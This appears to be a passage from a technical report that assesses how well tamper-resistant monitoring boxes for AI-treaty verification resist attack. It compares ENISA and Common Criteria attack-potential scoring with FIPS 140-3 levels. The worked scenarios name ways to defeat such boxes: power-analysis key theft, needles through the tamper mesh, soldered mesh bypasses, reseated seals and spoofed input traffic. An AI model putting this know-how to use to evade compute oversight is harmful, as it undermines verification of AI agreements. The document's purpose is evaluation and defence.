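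Moving from specialised to bespoke equipment adds two points in each phase. Above €200,000, a higher price adds no more points, but an attack that needs several different types of bespoke equipment gets another two points per phase. The listed prices are for buying the tools, and an attacker may be able to rent one for much less. ENISA lets evaluators reconsider the bespoke category in such cases, and it expects to update the price list as the market changes.

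An attack is "not practical" if it would take too long or use up too many samples to be useful. A single entry of this kind gives the chip a High rating for that attack, whatever the other factors are. The time limit depends on what the key protects. A week-long attack on a bank card's own key is useless if the bank blocks lost cards within days, but a year-long attack may be worthwhile if the card holds a key for the whole system. ENISA suggests three to five years as a cautious general limit, because issuers normally replace a generation of cards in about that time. The monitoring box resembles the system-wide case, since a stolen signing key stays useful until inspectors replace it.

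For samples there is a formula. If the manufacturer expects to make *n* units, identification becomes impractical at the smaller of 2,000 samples and

*n* / (1 + (log *n*)²),

rounded down. For exploitation, the limit is the smaller of 500 samples and the same expression with a cube in place of the square. With 20,000 units, the limits are 1,025 and 248 samples. A developer that made only 500 chips for a treaty would reach them at 60 and 24. An attack that used up 60 chips in identification would then count as impractical even if the host state already had all 500 in its data centres.

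### Three months of testing

At AVA_VAN.5, ENISA expects testing a new chip to take about three person-months once the evaluators have finished their analysis on paper. Testing a product built on an already certified chip takes one to three person-months. Laboratories may depart from these figures if they give the certification body their reasons.

ENISA adds that an evaluator is "unlikely to spend more than 3 months attacking the TOE", but a government laboratory doesn't have to observe that limit. Evaluators have to estimate how long the easiest attack would take from start to finish, and the score doesn't depend directly on how long they worked. They can use the row for more than four months only if they extrapolate from measurements, such as the number of power readings that each part of a key requires, rather than rely on intuition or a lucky success. If the developer disputes a well-founded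 estimate, the laboratory has to run extra tests. If the parties still disagree about the score, the certification body decides.

To save time, developers can lend laboratories *open samples*, chips on which evaluators can run their own software and bypass some of the protections. For example, evaluators may want to find the spot on a chip where a flash of laser light causes a useful error. An ordinary chip might shut itself down permanently after a few tries, so the search could destroy many chips. On an open sample, evaluators can scan the whole surface to find the spot, then return to the real product. Developers can also provide "samples with known secrets", for which evaluators choose the key themselves so they can check whether an attack has recovered it.

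Attackers would not normally have such samples, so evaluators calculate the score twice. One calculation estimates what the attack would require without the samples. The other scores what the evaluators did with them and adds 2, 5 or 9 points, depending on how closely the developer guards them. The lower total counts, except when the attack would be impractical without the samples. Such an attack is rated impractical if the samples are not public and the developer formally declares that users cannot reach the same function on chips in the field. ENISA requires a new assessment if the developer later changes that declaration.

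Evaluators must also consider "sibling products", chips already on sale that resemble the certified one but have fewer protections. An attacker could practise on a sibling instead of stealing an open sample, which lowers the points. Verification hardware could have a similar problem, because the host state may insist on test units before it accepts the monitoring box. If the developer let the host's engineers run their own software on the security chip under a non-disclosure agreement, the test units would count as restricted open samples and add 2 points, compared with 9 for closely guarded ones.

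### Sealed boxes

The table for sealed boxes began with payment terminals, the machines on which shoppers enter their PINs. According to the Joint Interpretation Library, its figures are based on a scoring document for such terminals from June 2011. ENISA's current version has six factors in each phase:

| Factor | Level | Identification | Exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | More than one month | 5 | 7 |
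| | Up to one month | 3 | 4 |
| | Up to one week | 2 | 3 |
| | Up to one day | 1 | 2 |
| | Less than one hour | 0 | 0 |
| Expertise | Multiple experts | 5 | 6 |
| | Expert | 2 | 3 |
| | Proficient | 1 | 1 |
| | Layman | 0 | 0 |
| Knowledge of the TOE | Sensitive | 3 | 4 |
| | Restricted | 2 | 2 |
| | Public | 0 | 0 |
| Access to the TOE (one sample) | Fully operational | 4 | 4 |
| | Functional | 2 | 2 |
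| | Non-functional | 1 | 1 |
| Equipment | Multiple bespoke | 7 | 8 |
| | Bespoke | 5 | 6 |
| | Specialised | 3 | 4 |
| | Standard | 1 | 2 |
| | None | 0 | 0 |
| Window of opportunity | None | Attack not possible | Attack not possible |
| | Difficult | 4 | 5 |
| | Moderate | 2 | 3 |
| | Easy | 1 | 1 |
| | Unlimited | 0 | 0 |

A total below 14 points gets no rating. The box resists attackers with Basic attack potential at 14 to 15.5 points, Enhanced-Basic at 16 to 24.5, Moderate at 25 to 34.5, and High at 35 or more.

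Evaluators measure time in working hours, with 8 to a day, 40 to a week and 180 to a month. If a machine can run unattended, they divide its running time by three, because it can run 24 hours a day while a person works eight. The points for time stop rising after one month in each phase, much earlier than in the general table.

A non-functional sample lacks the final firmware (the device's built-in software) and is useful mainly for studying the mechanical design. A functional sample has the firmware but no live keys. A fully operational sample could go straight into service. For the monitoring box, the three samples might be a shell with its mesh, a complete unit with test keys, and a unit whose signatures the inspecting side would accept.

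Extra samples raise the score through a multiplier:

| Number of samples | Multiplier |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.5 |
| 3–4 | 2 |
| 5–10 | 4 |
| More than 10 | 5 |

If an attack needs two non-functional and two functional samples, the sum is 1 × 1.5 + 2 × 1.5 = 4.5 points. But four functional samples would also work and score only 2 × 2 = 4 points, so evaluators use 4. For payment terminals, ENISA expects most attacks to need one or two samples in identification and one in exploitation. Evaluators have to justify a higher number.

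The window of opportunity has much shorter limits here than in the general table. Access is rated easy if the attack needs less than an hour, moderate if it needs less than a day, and difficult if it needs a week or more. ENISA gives no level for attacks that need between a day and a week, so an evaluator has to use judgement for one that takes a weekend in the server room.

ENISA also describes attacks that evaluators should consider, and several target parts of the monitoring box. An attacker might loosen a seal with hot air and put it back, which can be easy or very hard depending on the seal. They might also pass a needle between two wires of the mesh, or bridge the mesh's connector with solder so that the sensors no longer detect a cut. Studying the layout of the wires improves the odds, which is why the secret drawings were valuable in the seven-week attack. An attacker could also try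 to cut the battery or disable the erasing circuit with a burst of energy, but might have only a very short time before the key disappears.

### The seven-week attack again

Under the general table, the outsider's attack on the monitoring box scored 28 points, which was compatible with AVA_VAN.5. The sealed-box table requires dividing the seven weeks between the phases. Suppose the expert spends four weeks (160 hours) devising the attack in a private workshop, using two boxes that contain test keys, and three weeks (120 hours) repeating it on a box in service. Both periods are less than a month.

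| Factor | Identification | Points | Exploitation | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Four weeks | 3 | Three weeks | 4 |
| Expertise | Expert | 2 | Expert | 3 |
| Knowledge of the TOE | Sensitive mesh layout | 3 | Already in the script | 0 |
| Access to the TOE | Two functional samples, 2 × 1.5 | 3 | One fully operational sample | 4 |
| Equipment | Specialised | 3 | Specialised | 4 |
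| Window of opportunity | Unlimited, in the workshop | 0 | Difficult | 5 |
| **Total** | | **14** | | **20** |

The sum is 34 points, one short of the top band. If this is the lowest-scoring attack, the box resists attackers only up to Moderate, so it meets AVA_VAN.4 but not AVA_VAN.5.

The margin is thin enough that small details could change the rating. If the expert needed a third practice box, the multiplier would rise to 2, the practice boxes would score 4 points instead of 3, and the total of 35 would be enough for AVA_VAN.5. The rating also depends on the version of the table. The text of ENISA's *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes* (2023), the version before the current one, put any sample that worked as designed in the highest sample category. The two practice boxes would probably have belonged there and scored 4 × 1.5 = 6 points, bringing the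 total to 37, which is also enough for AVA_VAN.5. This is uncertain because the summary table in that version labelled both the 2-point and the 4-point rows "functional samples without working keys".

A shared signing key would lower the rating much more. If the developer had put the same key in every monitoring box, including the two in the workshop, those two would count as fully operational and score 6 points, bringing identification to 17. Exploitation would score 0, because the expert could forge the signatures of every installed box without touching one. With a total of 17, the design would resist only Enhanced-Basic attackers and drop to AVA_VAN.3. Giving each box its own key avoids this at little cost.

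### Why the tables disagree

The table below breaks down the points for the seven-week attack. It includes points from the smartcard table for comparison, although a laboratory would not use that table for a unit the size of a rack server. Where an attack has two phases, each figure is the sum of both.

| | General table | Sealed boxes | Smartcards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 7 | 7 | 9 |
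| Expertise | 6 | 5 | 9 |
| Knowledge of the TOE | 7 | 3 | 4 |
| Samples and window of opportunity | 4 | 12 | 0 |
| Equipment | 4 | 7 | 7 |
| **Total** | **28** | **34** | **29** |
| Needed for AVA_VAN.5 | 25 | 35 | 31 |
| Highest level met | AVA_VAN.5 | AVA_VAN.4 | AVA_VAN.4 |

The attack scores 28 points on the general table and 34 on the sealed-box table, but the sealed-box table's top threshold is ten points higher. The two scores are therefore not directly comparable.

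Much of the disagreement between the tables comes from how they credit secrecy. Keeping the mesh layout secret earns 7 of the 25 points required for the top level in the general table, but only 3 of 35 in the sealed-box table. ENISA is wary of giving secrets too much credit, and evaluators have to explain why an attacker could not use more time and expertise in place of critical information. If the developer published the layout and nothing else about the attack changed, the totals would be 21, 31 and 25, and the box would meet AVA_VAN.4 under all three tables. The European tables give the more stable result for verification hardware, whose design may have to be open to both sides.

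Access has the opposite effect. Samples and the window of opportunity account for 12 of the 34 points in the sealed-box table, compared with 4 of 28 in the general table. The higher share makes sense for a payment terminal in a busy shop, where a criminal is very unlikely to get three weeks of undisturbed work, but it is much harder to justify for a box in the attacker's own building.

A treaty that required only "AVA_VAN.5" could lead to a dispute over this box, because it passes under the general table and fails under the European one. The treaty would have to specify the scoring table, its version, and what happens to installed boxes when a new version appears.

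## What the FIPS 140 physical security levels certify

A treaty could avoid disputes over scoring tables by requiring a FIPS 140 level instead, because FIPS 140 does not score attacks. It lists protections that a cryptographic module must have, and an accredited laboratory checks that they are present and work.

### What the standard covers

The current version, FIPS 140-3, contains few technical requirements of its own. It applies two international standards, as NIST announced in the Federal Register (2019). ISO/IEC 19790 sets the requirements, and ISO/IEC 24759 specifies how laboratories test for them. NIST can modify both through a series of supplements.

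ISO/IEC 19790 defines four levels in each of 11 areas, according to NIST's guide *FIPS 140-3 Standards*. The areas include physical security, user authentication, key handling, self-tests, and "non-invasive" security, which concerns attacks such as power analysis that leave the device intact.

The levels are meant to suit data of different value and places with different degrees of protection. NIST's examples of places range from a guarded facility to "a completely unprotected location". A host state's data centre is arguably worse than an unprotected location, because the attacker runs the building. The standard is also for sensitive but unclassified information, so a FIPS 140 level alone does not qualify a device to protect the classified information that foreign intelligence services most want.

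*FIPS 140-3 Derived Test Requirements (DTR)* (Schaffer, 2020) requires testers to describe the method and tools used in each hands-on test and summarise the results, not just give a yes-or-no answer. A treaty body that obtained the laboratory's report would learn far more than the public certificate shows.

### Which version applies in late 2026

FIPS 140-3 took effect in September 2019, and NIST began accepting modules for validation under it a year later. Government agencies could still choose modules certified under the older FIPS 140-2 for new systems through 21 September 2026. *FIPS 140-2 Sunset* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that FIPS 140-2 certificates have now moved to "Historical" status. Agencies may keep these modules in existing systems, but a new device like the monitoring box would need a FIPS 140-3 certificate.

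NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Transition Effort* says there are few major technical changes between FIPS 140-2 and FIPS 140-3, but some of them affect physical security. For example, AMD's guide to the levels, *Physical Security*, notes that Level 3 now requires tamper-evident seals with unique numbers or other distinguishing marks.

ISO/IEC published a third edition of its standard 19790 in February 2025, but FIPS 140-3 does not adopt new editions automatically. Schaffer specifies the 2012 edition of 19790, with corrections from 2015, and the 2017 edition of 24759. NIST's transition page, updated in April 2026, still named those editions and gave no date for a switch. According to *Highlights from ICMC 2025* (2025), by the testing laboratory atsec, Carolyn French went through parts of the new edition at a 2025 conference that will need official guidance before a switch. One of the additions is device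 attestation, which could matter for AI chips that sign statements about their work.

Guidance can change the tests even when the standard stays the same. NIST's *FIPS 140-3 IG and RFG Announcements* lists a new item on environmental testing from 20 November 2026 and one from September 2025 on reusing evidence from earlier physical tests. A treaty that named only "FIPS 140-3" would leave some details of the tests to whatever guidance was in force at the time.

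### The four physical levels

Each level adds to the one below it. The table draws on overviews by atsec (2019) and atsec (2024).

| Level | Case and seals | Heat, cold and voltage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Production-grade parts | No requirement |
| 2 | Opaque case or coating that shows tampering | No requirement |
| 3 | Strong case or coating, individually identifiable seals, protection against probes, and a response when someone opens a cover or door | Built-in protection or laboratory testing |
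| 4 | Detection and response over the whole enclosure | Built-in protection, plus defences against deliberately induced faults |

**Level 1** requires little more than ordinary commercial components with standard protective coatings. The tester confirms this by reading the developer's documents and inspecting the module. A server with a removable lid could pass, since the module doesn't have to stop or reveal an intruder at this level.

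**Level 2** adds tamper evidence and requires an opaque case, so that an attacker cannot study the circuits through a vent or a translucent coating. The tester shines a strong light into the openings and tries to get in without leaving a mark. NIST's *Test Evidence Workstream*, part of a project to automate validation, gives the example of trying to peel off a tamper-evident sticker. The module fails if the sticker comes off whole and can be put back without a trace. A module can pass Level 2 without erasing anything or sounding an alarm.

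At **Level 3**, the module must immediately erase every unprotected secret, broadly meaning every key it stores without encryption, when someone opens a cover or door. The tester opens each cover and checks that the keys are gone. The tester also pushes probes through the vents and attacks the case, which passes if forcing it would probably wreck the module.

Level 3 also covers abnormal temperatures and voltages. Extreme cold can make a memory chip hold its contents after the power goes off, and an abnormal voltage can make a processor misbehave. The developer can either build in sensors that shut the module down or erase its keys outside the normal range, or have the laboratory test whether the module's secrets stay safe beyond that range.

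**Level 4** extends detection from the covers to the entire enclosure. A drill through the side of a Level 3 case might miss every switch, but at Level 4 it must trigger erasure of the keys. Testers try to cut, drill, grind or dissolve a way through, and the module passes if it detects the attempt and erases its keys before the testers can reach them. The module must also have built-in environmental protection and withstand attempts to induce faults, such as a brief voltage drop timed to make the processor skip a security check.

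Much of this work needs only simple tools. NIST's management manual for the programme suggests craft knives, a magnifying glass, dentist's picks, a rotary tool, a hammer, chisels, a heat gun and spray coolant, with goggles and gloves for chemical tests, though each laboratory chooses its own equipment. Every hand tool on the list would count as "standard" on ENISA's price scale, two categories below the ion beams and electron microscopes that a government laboratory might use.

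### The first Level 4 device

IBM's 4758, a secure coprocessor that plugged into a server, received the first Level 4 validation in 1998, under the original FIPS 140-1. IBM wrapped its circuit board in a flexible sheet of fine conducting lines and set the whole package in resin. Drilling or dissolving a way in would break or short-circuit a line, which would make the card erase its secrets. Other sensors monitored temperature, voltage and radiation, since both cold and radiation can preserve traces of a key in memory after the card tries to erase it.

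The validation covered the hardware and the firmware that started the card and controlled what software could run on it. The envelope and sensors had to pass the Level 4 physical tests. Level 4 also required a formal model of the security rules, so IBM's engineers described the start-up firmware mathematically as well as submitting it for testing. The certificate did not cover the banking programs that customers later ran on the card.

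The 4758, a commercial product, met the Level 4 requirements almost three decades ago, but its validation did not measure how long a well-funded laboratory would have needed to get past the envelope.

### The overall level and side channels

Certificates show an *overall* level, which is the lowest level the module reaches in any area that applies to it:

overall level = min(*L*₁, …, *L*ₙ).

A box with Level 4 physical security and Level 2 user authentication is therefore a Level 2 module overall. The certificate lists areas with a different level as exceptions. Buyers who read only the overall level could reject a very strong enclosure because of a weak login procedure.

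The minimum that sets the overall level leaves out areas that do not apply. In November 2026 the programme validated the Go Cryptographic Module, a software library, at overall Level 1. The certificate, published under NIST's *Cryptographic Module Validation Program* (2016), marks both physical and non-invasive security "N/A". That is reasonable for software, which has no case to break open. But a treaty that required only an overall level could admit a device whose validated part was a program running on an unprotected computer, so the treaty should specify the physical level separately.

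Non-invasive security matters a great deal for the monitoring box, because the expert in the seven-week attack got the signing key from the security chip's power draw. Attacks that read secrets from power, timing or radio emissions are called *side-channel* attacks. According to atsec's summary, the developer must document the defences against these attacks and how well they work at Levels 1 and 2, and the laboratory must test the defences at Levels 3 and 4.

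The test needs a measure of how much leakage is acceptable. NIST assigned this to SP 800-140F, a supplement it published in 2020. It released a draft revision in August 2021, which its list of standards still showed as a draft in November 2025. A buyer should therefore check what the certificate records under non-invasive security, and ask for the test results if there are any. If the entry is "N/A", the certificate doesn't show whether someone could read the key from outside the enclosure, even at Level 4.

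### A list of protections instead of a points budget

FIPS 140 testers have some freedom in where to drill and which tool to use, but, unlike Common Criteria evaluators, they do not have to estimate how much effort the easiest attack would take.

Suppose two boxes erase their keys in every Level 4 test, so both are Level 4. A specialist could slip a needle through the first box's mesh after three days of work, but would need seven months for the second. In the general Common Criteria table, the first attack would get 1 point for elapsed time and the second would get 19.

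FIPS 140 gains consistency in return. NIST says the methods in ISO/IEC 24759 are designed to be highly objective and to give consistent results across laboratories. CCMB hopes only to remove some of the subjectivity from its scores. Two laboratories are more likely to agree on whether a key is erased when the lid opens than on whether an unknown attacker would need six weeks or ten.

A FIPS 140 level also specifies what kind of protection a device has, which an AVA_VAN level does not. A box with no seals and no key erasure could in principle reach AVA_VAN.5 by being very hard to enter, and an attacker who did get in might leave no sign of it. That box would fail FIPS 140 Level 2. Since a treaty designer wants to notice tampering, the FIPS 140 requirements fit the purpose better in this respect, although they give no probability either.

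### The monitoring box at each level

The developer must first decide where the validated module ends. Schaffer requires a diagram that marks this boundary and labels the connections across it. The cheapest choice would be to validate only the security chip that holds the signing key. The chip could then earn a high level while the recorder beside it had no rating. A host state could disconnect the recorder, wire its own computer to the chip and have the chip sign invented hashes. The key would never leave the chip, so the certificate would still be accurate.

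With the recorder, chip and mesh all inside the boundary, this attack requires breaking into the module. The incoming fibres are still outside, so the host state could feed the module false traffic without touching the case, and no FIPS 140 physical security level covers that.

Level 2 protection depends on seals, which work only if someone inspects them and can tell an original from a copy. Inspectors visit the monitoring box twice a year, so a broken seal could go unnoticed for almost six months, ample time for a host state's workshop to make a replacement. Level 2 does not require seals with individual marks, and if all the seals look alike, the host state needs only another from the same roll. The monitoring box's uniquely patterned seals offer better protection, but checking them requires good photographs and trained inspectors, which the laboratory does not test.

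Level 3 would require the box to erase its key when someone opened the lid. The host state would instead break through a wall of the box, so the developer put a mesh around all the electronics. The mesh and sensors make Level 4 a plausible target if the laboratory finds no gap where the fibres and power cable enter.

When the box erases its key, the inspectors see its signatures stop and have to decide whether somebody attacked the box or something broke. Environmental protection makes this harder, because the box could also erase its key after a failure of the data centre's cooling or power supply, both of which the host state controls.

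Suppose, for illustration, that 500 boxes are in service and faults erase the keys of one in a hundred each year, so inspectors should expect about five blank boxes a year. If the host state ruins two more while practising an attack, they find about seven. But faults alone would produce seven or more in roughly one year out of four, so a count of seven would be weak evidence of an attack. To help tell attacks from faults, the developer could add a log of sensor readings that survives the erasure, and inspectors could take every blank box away for examination. A FIPS 140 level guarantees neither the log nor the inspectors' right to remove the box.

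### The case for a purchasing minimum

The levels are most convincing as a minimum requirement for considering a device further. For federal agencies, NIST's *Cryptographic Module Validation Program* overview treats data behind unvalidated cryptography as unprotected. Even a sceptical article, 808bits' *FIPS 140-3 is not a security guarantee, and auditors know it* (2026), calls "no validation, no purchase" a sensible floor and credits the programme with driving bogus cryptographic products off the market.

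This argument applies especially to verification hardware, since small teams may have to build it quickly and for the first time. Their most likely mistakes are ordinary ones, such as the forgotten testing port that exposed the monitoring box's key in an attack rated at 8 points. A tester who checks every labelled connection on the developer's diagram against the real module has a fair chance of finding such a port. The programme is also open to unusual devices. NIST's list of modules under test on 28 November 2026 includes one for a cockpit voice and flight data recorder, whose records, like those of verification hardware, have to be trustworthy after something has gone wrong.

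Meeting a minimum FIPS 140 level takes time, however. Version 3.5 of the cryptographic library OpenSSL was released in April 2025, and its FIPS module received a certificate about 19 months later (Hurst, 2026, *When can regulated systems move to post-quantum cryptography?*). Validation could therefore take longer than the several months that Harack and colleagues allowed for a whole network recorder.

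Ready-made parts would help, but a developer who wanted the box's signatures to stay trustworthy for decades would have few validated devices to start from. Hurst's collection held 854 public FIPS 140-3 records in December 2026. Only 23 covered either of two new algorithms designed to resist quantum computers, and six of those were for hardware security modules.

The certificate also applies to only one version in one configuration. According to 808bits, a sales engineer at a large maker of hardware security modules estimated that over 90 per cent of customers buy the validated product and then switch off its validated mode. That is one person's estimate, but a treaty should still bar the host state's staff from changing the mode of a monitoring box. If someone discovers a serious flaw, the programme can revoke the certificate, and federal agencies must then stop using the module. It may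 also leave the certificate active while the developer prepares a correction. Treaty inspectors would need their own rule for what to do until the flaw is fixed, because removing every box at once would leave them with no records.

As a minimum, a treaty could require the monitoring box to meet physical security Level 4 under FIPS 140-3, keep the recorder and the key inside the same boundary, and come with side-channel test results that inspectors can read. A red team could then start by attacking the tamper-detection mesh instead of spending its first weeks finding basic flaws, such as a lid with no tamper switch.

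## What kind of number a resistance grade is

A minimum requirement needs only a ranking. A treaty body that insists on FIPS 140 Level 4 assumes that Level 4 protects a box better than Level 3, but doesn't need to know how much better. The rule for deterring a cheat, *p* × *C* > *G*, needs more than a ranking because it multiplies the probability of detection by the cost of exposure. Few people would substitute a FIPS level for *p*, but a Common Criteria total is easier to mistake for a measurement because evaluators add up points to get it, as if they were lengths. If 28 points meant twice the difficulty of 14, a designer could hope to convert points into percentages.

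### Four kinds of scale

The usual way to classify such numbers comes from the psychologist Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*. A committee of British scientists had debated for seven years whether anyone can measure human sensation, without agreeing. Stevens thought their disagreement was about the meaning of "measurement". The article defines measurement broadly, as giving numerals to things according to rules, and distinguishes four kinds of scale by how people can change the numerals without losing the information they carry.

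| Scale | What the numbers convey | Harmless changes | Example from the monitoring box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Identity | Swapping any two labels | Serial number |
| Ordinal | Order | Any change that keeps the order | FIPS 140 physical level |
| Interval | Order and equal differences | Multiplying by a positive constant, adding a constant | Sensor temperature in °C |
| Ratio | Order, equal differences and equal ratios | Multiplying by a positive constant | Days since the last inspection |

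Converting Celsius to Fahrenheit is one of the harmless changes, and it shows why 20 °C is not twice as hot as 10 °C. The same temperatures are 68 and 50 degrees in Fahrenheit, so the "twice" came only from where the Celsius scale starts. Fourteen days, however, are twice as long as seven in any unit. The classic example of an ordinal scale is the hardness of minerals, which geologists rank by seeing which mineral scratches which.

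According to Stevens, a scale is not even an interval scale if it still serves its purpose after all its values are squared. Common Criteria evaluators use a total only to see which band it falls into. If they squared every total and the thresholds of 10, 14, 20 and 25, every product would keep its AVA_VAN level. The total is therefore ordinal in this use, as are the AVA_VAN and FIPS 140 levels.

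Averages are unreliable on such a scale. Suppose two laboratories each test two designs and report the lowest-scoring attack they found on each. Design A scores 18 and 32, and design B scores 24 and 24, so A has the higher average, 25 against 24. If the committee that set the points had given the 32-point attack only 26, the attacks would have kept their order, but A's average would have fallen to 22, below B's. The lowest score is safer to use because finding it requires only the order of the attacks, and it favours B in both cases.

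### Why the total has no unit

The argument against reading more than an order into the total runs as follows:

1. Standards bodies choose the points by convention.
2. The five factors can partly replace one another, at rates that differ from attack to attack.
3. A sum of conventional points for such factors has no unit.
4. Equal gaps between totals therefore need not mean equal gaps in difficulty, and 28 points do not mean twice the difficulty of 14.

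Other bodies have borrowed the table and changed its points, which shows that the points are a convention. An attack that takes two months scores 7 points for time in CCMB's general table. It scores 10 in the version for cars in *Security requirements for automotive on-board networks based on dark-side scenarios* (Ruddle, Ward and colleagues, 2009). It scores 17 in the car industry's standard, ISO/SAE 21434, according to the values reproduced in *Automotive Hardware Attacks* (Breier and Hou, 2026). The seven-week attack on the monitoring box would total 28, 31 and 38 points respectively, although the box and the attack are the same.

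CCMB accepts that attackers can trade one factor for another, but the points assume the same trade-off for every attack. Needing an expert instead of a proficient engineer adds 3 points, as does needing two months instead of one. Yet an expert might save months when searching for the right spot to hit with a laser, and no time while a computer tries one key after another. The factors also interact, since a layman can do little with an ion beam, but the sum adds the same points for the equipment regardless of who operates it.

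One point for time corresponds to six extra days at the bottom of the scale, about ten days between one month and four, and about fifteen between four months and six, so the points have no fixed unit. They also don't work like decibels, where adding a fixed number means multiplying by a fixed factor. If they did, every doubling of the time would add the same number of points, but going from one week to two adds 1 point, from one month to two adds 3, and from two months to four adds 6.

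### The defence from experience

The total can still be useful. Stevens allowed "a kind of pragmatic sanction" for arithmetic on ordinal numbers because it often leads to fruitful results, but he warned that the error grows as the steps become more unequal. Some statisticians object to treating the four scale types as rules. Velleman and Wilkinson complain in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading* that designers of statistical software adopted the types without answering old criticisms of them. The handbook chapter *Representational Measurement Theory* says that critics correctly saw that the classical models of physical measurement mostly did not fit psychology, but wrongly concluded that no sound psychological measurement was possible.

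A sum without a unit can work well. Doctors score a newborn's condition by giving 0, 1 or 2 points for each of five signs, such as heart rate and breathing, and adding them up. The points are set by convention, but doctors can compare the scores with what later happens to the babies.

The best defence of attack potential is that experienced laboratories have calibrated it in a similar way. Evaluators who have attacked many smartcards know which attacks were hard, and their working groups can adjust the points until the totals match what they know. This is reasonable for sorting smartcards, and the European tables did grow out of evaluation experience. But it checks the points against evaluators' judgement, whereas the doctors' check would require a record of who attacked which products, with what resources, and how often they succeeded. CCMB cites no such record in its annex on attack potential,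 and claims only that the method should give "a better indication" of resistance.

Experience also comes from particular products and attackers. This matters because two very different attacks can each be worth 19 points in the general table.

| Factor | Patient layman | Points | Team with inside knowledge | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | More than six months | 19 | One day | 0 |
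| Expertise | Layman | 0 | Multiple experts | 8 |
| Knowledge of the TOE | Public | 0 | Critical | 11 |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited | 0 | Unlimited | 0 |
| Equipment | Standard | 0 | Standard | 0 |
| **Total** | | **19** | | **19** |

If either attack were the one that required the least attack potential, the monitoring box would be at AVA_VAN.3, but the two attacks call for different defences. Replacing the box's signing key every few months would stop the layman, who would not finish in time, but not the team, which needs only a day. Better protection of the developer's secrets would stop only the team.

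The attacks also differ in who could carry them out. Almost anyone with enough patience could manage the layman's attack, while the other requires several specialists and information that only a few individuals hold. Laboratories may have found that criminals pose about the same danger either way, in which case 19 points for both would be a fair rating for a payment terminal. The two ratings would not be equal for an attacker that already employs the specialists and has an intelligence service to obtain the secrets. A calibration applies to a particular population of attackers as well as a type of product, and no laboratory has experience of host states attacking monitoring boxes.

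In the general table, 70 combinations of levels add up to 19. Breier and Hou offer a way to compare attacks without using the sum. One attack *dominates* another if it needs no more time, expertise, knowledge, access or equipment, and can do at least as much damage. Any sensible scoring must then rate it as at least as easy. For example, the forgotten testing port on the monitoring box dominates the seven-week attack because it is easier on all five factors and exposes the same key. Neither of the 19-point attacks dominates the other, so their tie comes purely from the choice of points. Dominance is reliable but leaves many pairs of attacks unordered, which is presumably why standards bodies prefer a total.

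### Above 25 points

Every total from 25 to 57 gets the same grade. That range includes 1,512 of the 2,560 combinations of levels that the general table allows, or 59 per cent, leaving aside those in which nobody could get enough access. The combinations are not equally common in practice, but the top band clearly covers a very wide range of attacks.

An attack at the bottom of that band takes a single expert seven months with an ordinary laptop, public documents and unlimited access (19 + 6 = 25). An attack at the top takes several experts more than six months and requires the developer's most closely held secrets, over a hundred samples and several purpose-built instruments. A rule that converts AVA_VAN levels into probabilities would have to assign the same figure to two devices whose easiest attacks differed this much.

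A treaty body could ask the laboratory for the points total instead of the level. That would recover some of the lost detail, but totals can only be ranked, and the laboratory would have one only if it had found a successful attack to score.

### Schemes that turn points into likelihood

Several industries nevertheless convert the points into what they call probability, likelihood or feasibility. The table shows three such mappings. ETSI, the European standards body for telecommunications, combines the points with the strength of the threat, so the last two columns show its mapping for a moderate threat and for the strongest, which it calls critical.

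| Points | Common Criteria band | EVITA attack probability | ISO/SAE 21434 feasibility | ETSI likelihood, moderate threat | ETSI likelihood, critical threat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–9 | Basic | 5 | High | Very likely | Very likely |
| 10–13 | Enhanced-Basic | 4 | High | Likely | Very likely |
| 14–19 | Moderate | 3 | Medium | Possible | Very likely |
| 20–24 | High | 2 | Low | Unlikely | Likely |
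| 25 and above | Beyond High | 1 | Very low | Very unlikely | Possible |

EVITA was an EU-funded project on car electronics that began in 2008. Ruddle and colleagues, who wrote its risk method, needed a probability of attack but had only a measure of difficulty, so they rated easier attacks as more probable. They reasoned that many people can carry out an easy attack and few can carry out a hard one, but they give no count of either group.

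They also assume that someone will attempt every attack that offers even a small benefit, and that an attacker strong enough for a system will definitely break it. On these assumptions, any one attacker either succeeds or fails, and the numbers from 1 to 5 reflect only how many attackers are strong enough. That can be useful to a carmaker facing a large and varied public, but a treaty designer faces one host state per data centre, and the number of other parties who could break the box does not affect whether that state can.

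EVITA's numbers do not behave like probabilities either. Ruddle and colleagues give an attack that needs several steps the lowest number among those steps, and when an attacker has several alternatives, they take the highest. Both operations suit an ordinal scale. Two steps rated 3 therefore give a 3 together, whereas two independent steps that each had a 50 per cent chance of success would have a 25 per cent chance of both succeeding.

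The next stage combines attack probability with the severity of harm, and it treats both as more than rankings. For harm other than injury, the risk level in EVITA's table always equals severity plus attack probability minus three, with a minimum of zero. Losses of about €10 from an Enhanced-Basic attack therefore get the same risk level, R2, as heavy losses across many vehicles from a Beyond High attack.

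ETSI (2025) has a more elaborate method that takes the attacker into account. Analysts add up points that are nearly the same as CCMB's and look up the band for the total. Separately, they rate the attacker's motivation and capability on five-step scales and combine these into a threat level. A table then turns the band and the threat level into a likelihood. Analysts give the likelihood a value from 1 to 3, multiply it by an impact from 1 to 3, and classify the risk as minor, major or critical.

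The seven-week attack on the monitoring box scores 28 points, and this example assumes that losing the key has the highest impact, worth 3. A criminal group with modest resources and some interest is a moderate threat, which at 28 points makes the likelihood "very unlikely", worth 1. The risk is then 1 × 3 = 3, which is major. A well-resourced state that has made the box a primary target is a critical threat, which raises the likelihood to "possible", worth 2, and the risk to 6, which is critical. The points are the same in both cases, so the difference in risk comes entirely from the judgement about the attacker.

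Even the label "possible", the middle of the likelihood scale, understates what ETSI writes about such a state. ETSI's example is a nation state with a cyber division, which "will be able to attack successfully" if it tries, even when the attack needs a potential beyond High.

Multiplying likelihood by impact, each rated from 1 to 3, also assumes ratios that nobody has established. An unlikely attack with high impact (1 × 3) and a likely attack with low impact (3 × 1) tie at 3. If ETSI had used 1, 2 and 5 for likelihood, which keeps the same order, the likely attack would have scored 5 and the unlikely one 3.

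ETSI's method has one rule that sets the points aside completely. Let *X* be the time a product must stay secure, *Y* the time needed to replace its protection, *T* the time needed to develop trust in the replacement, and *Z* the time an attacker needs to break the existing protection. The risk is critical, whatever the score, if

*X* + *Y* + *T* > *Z*.

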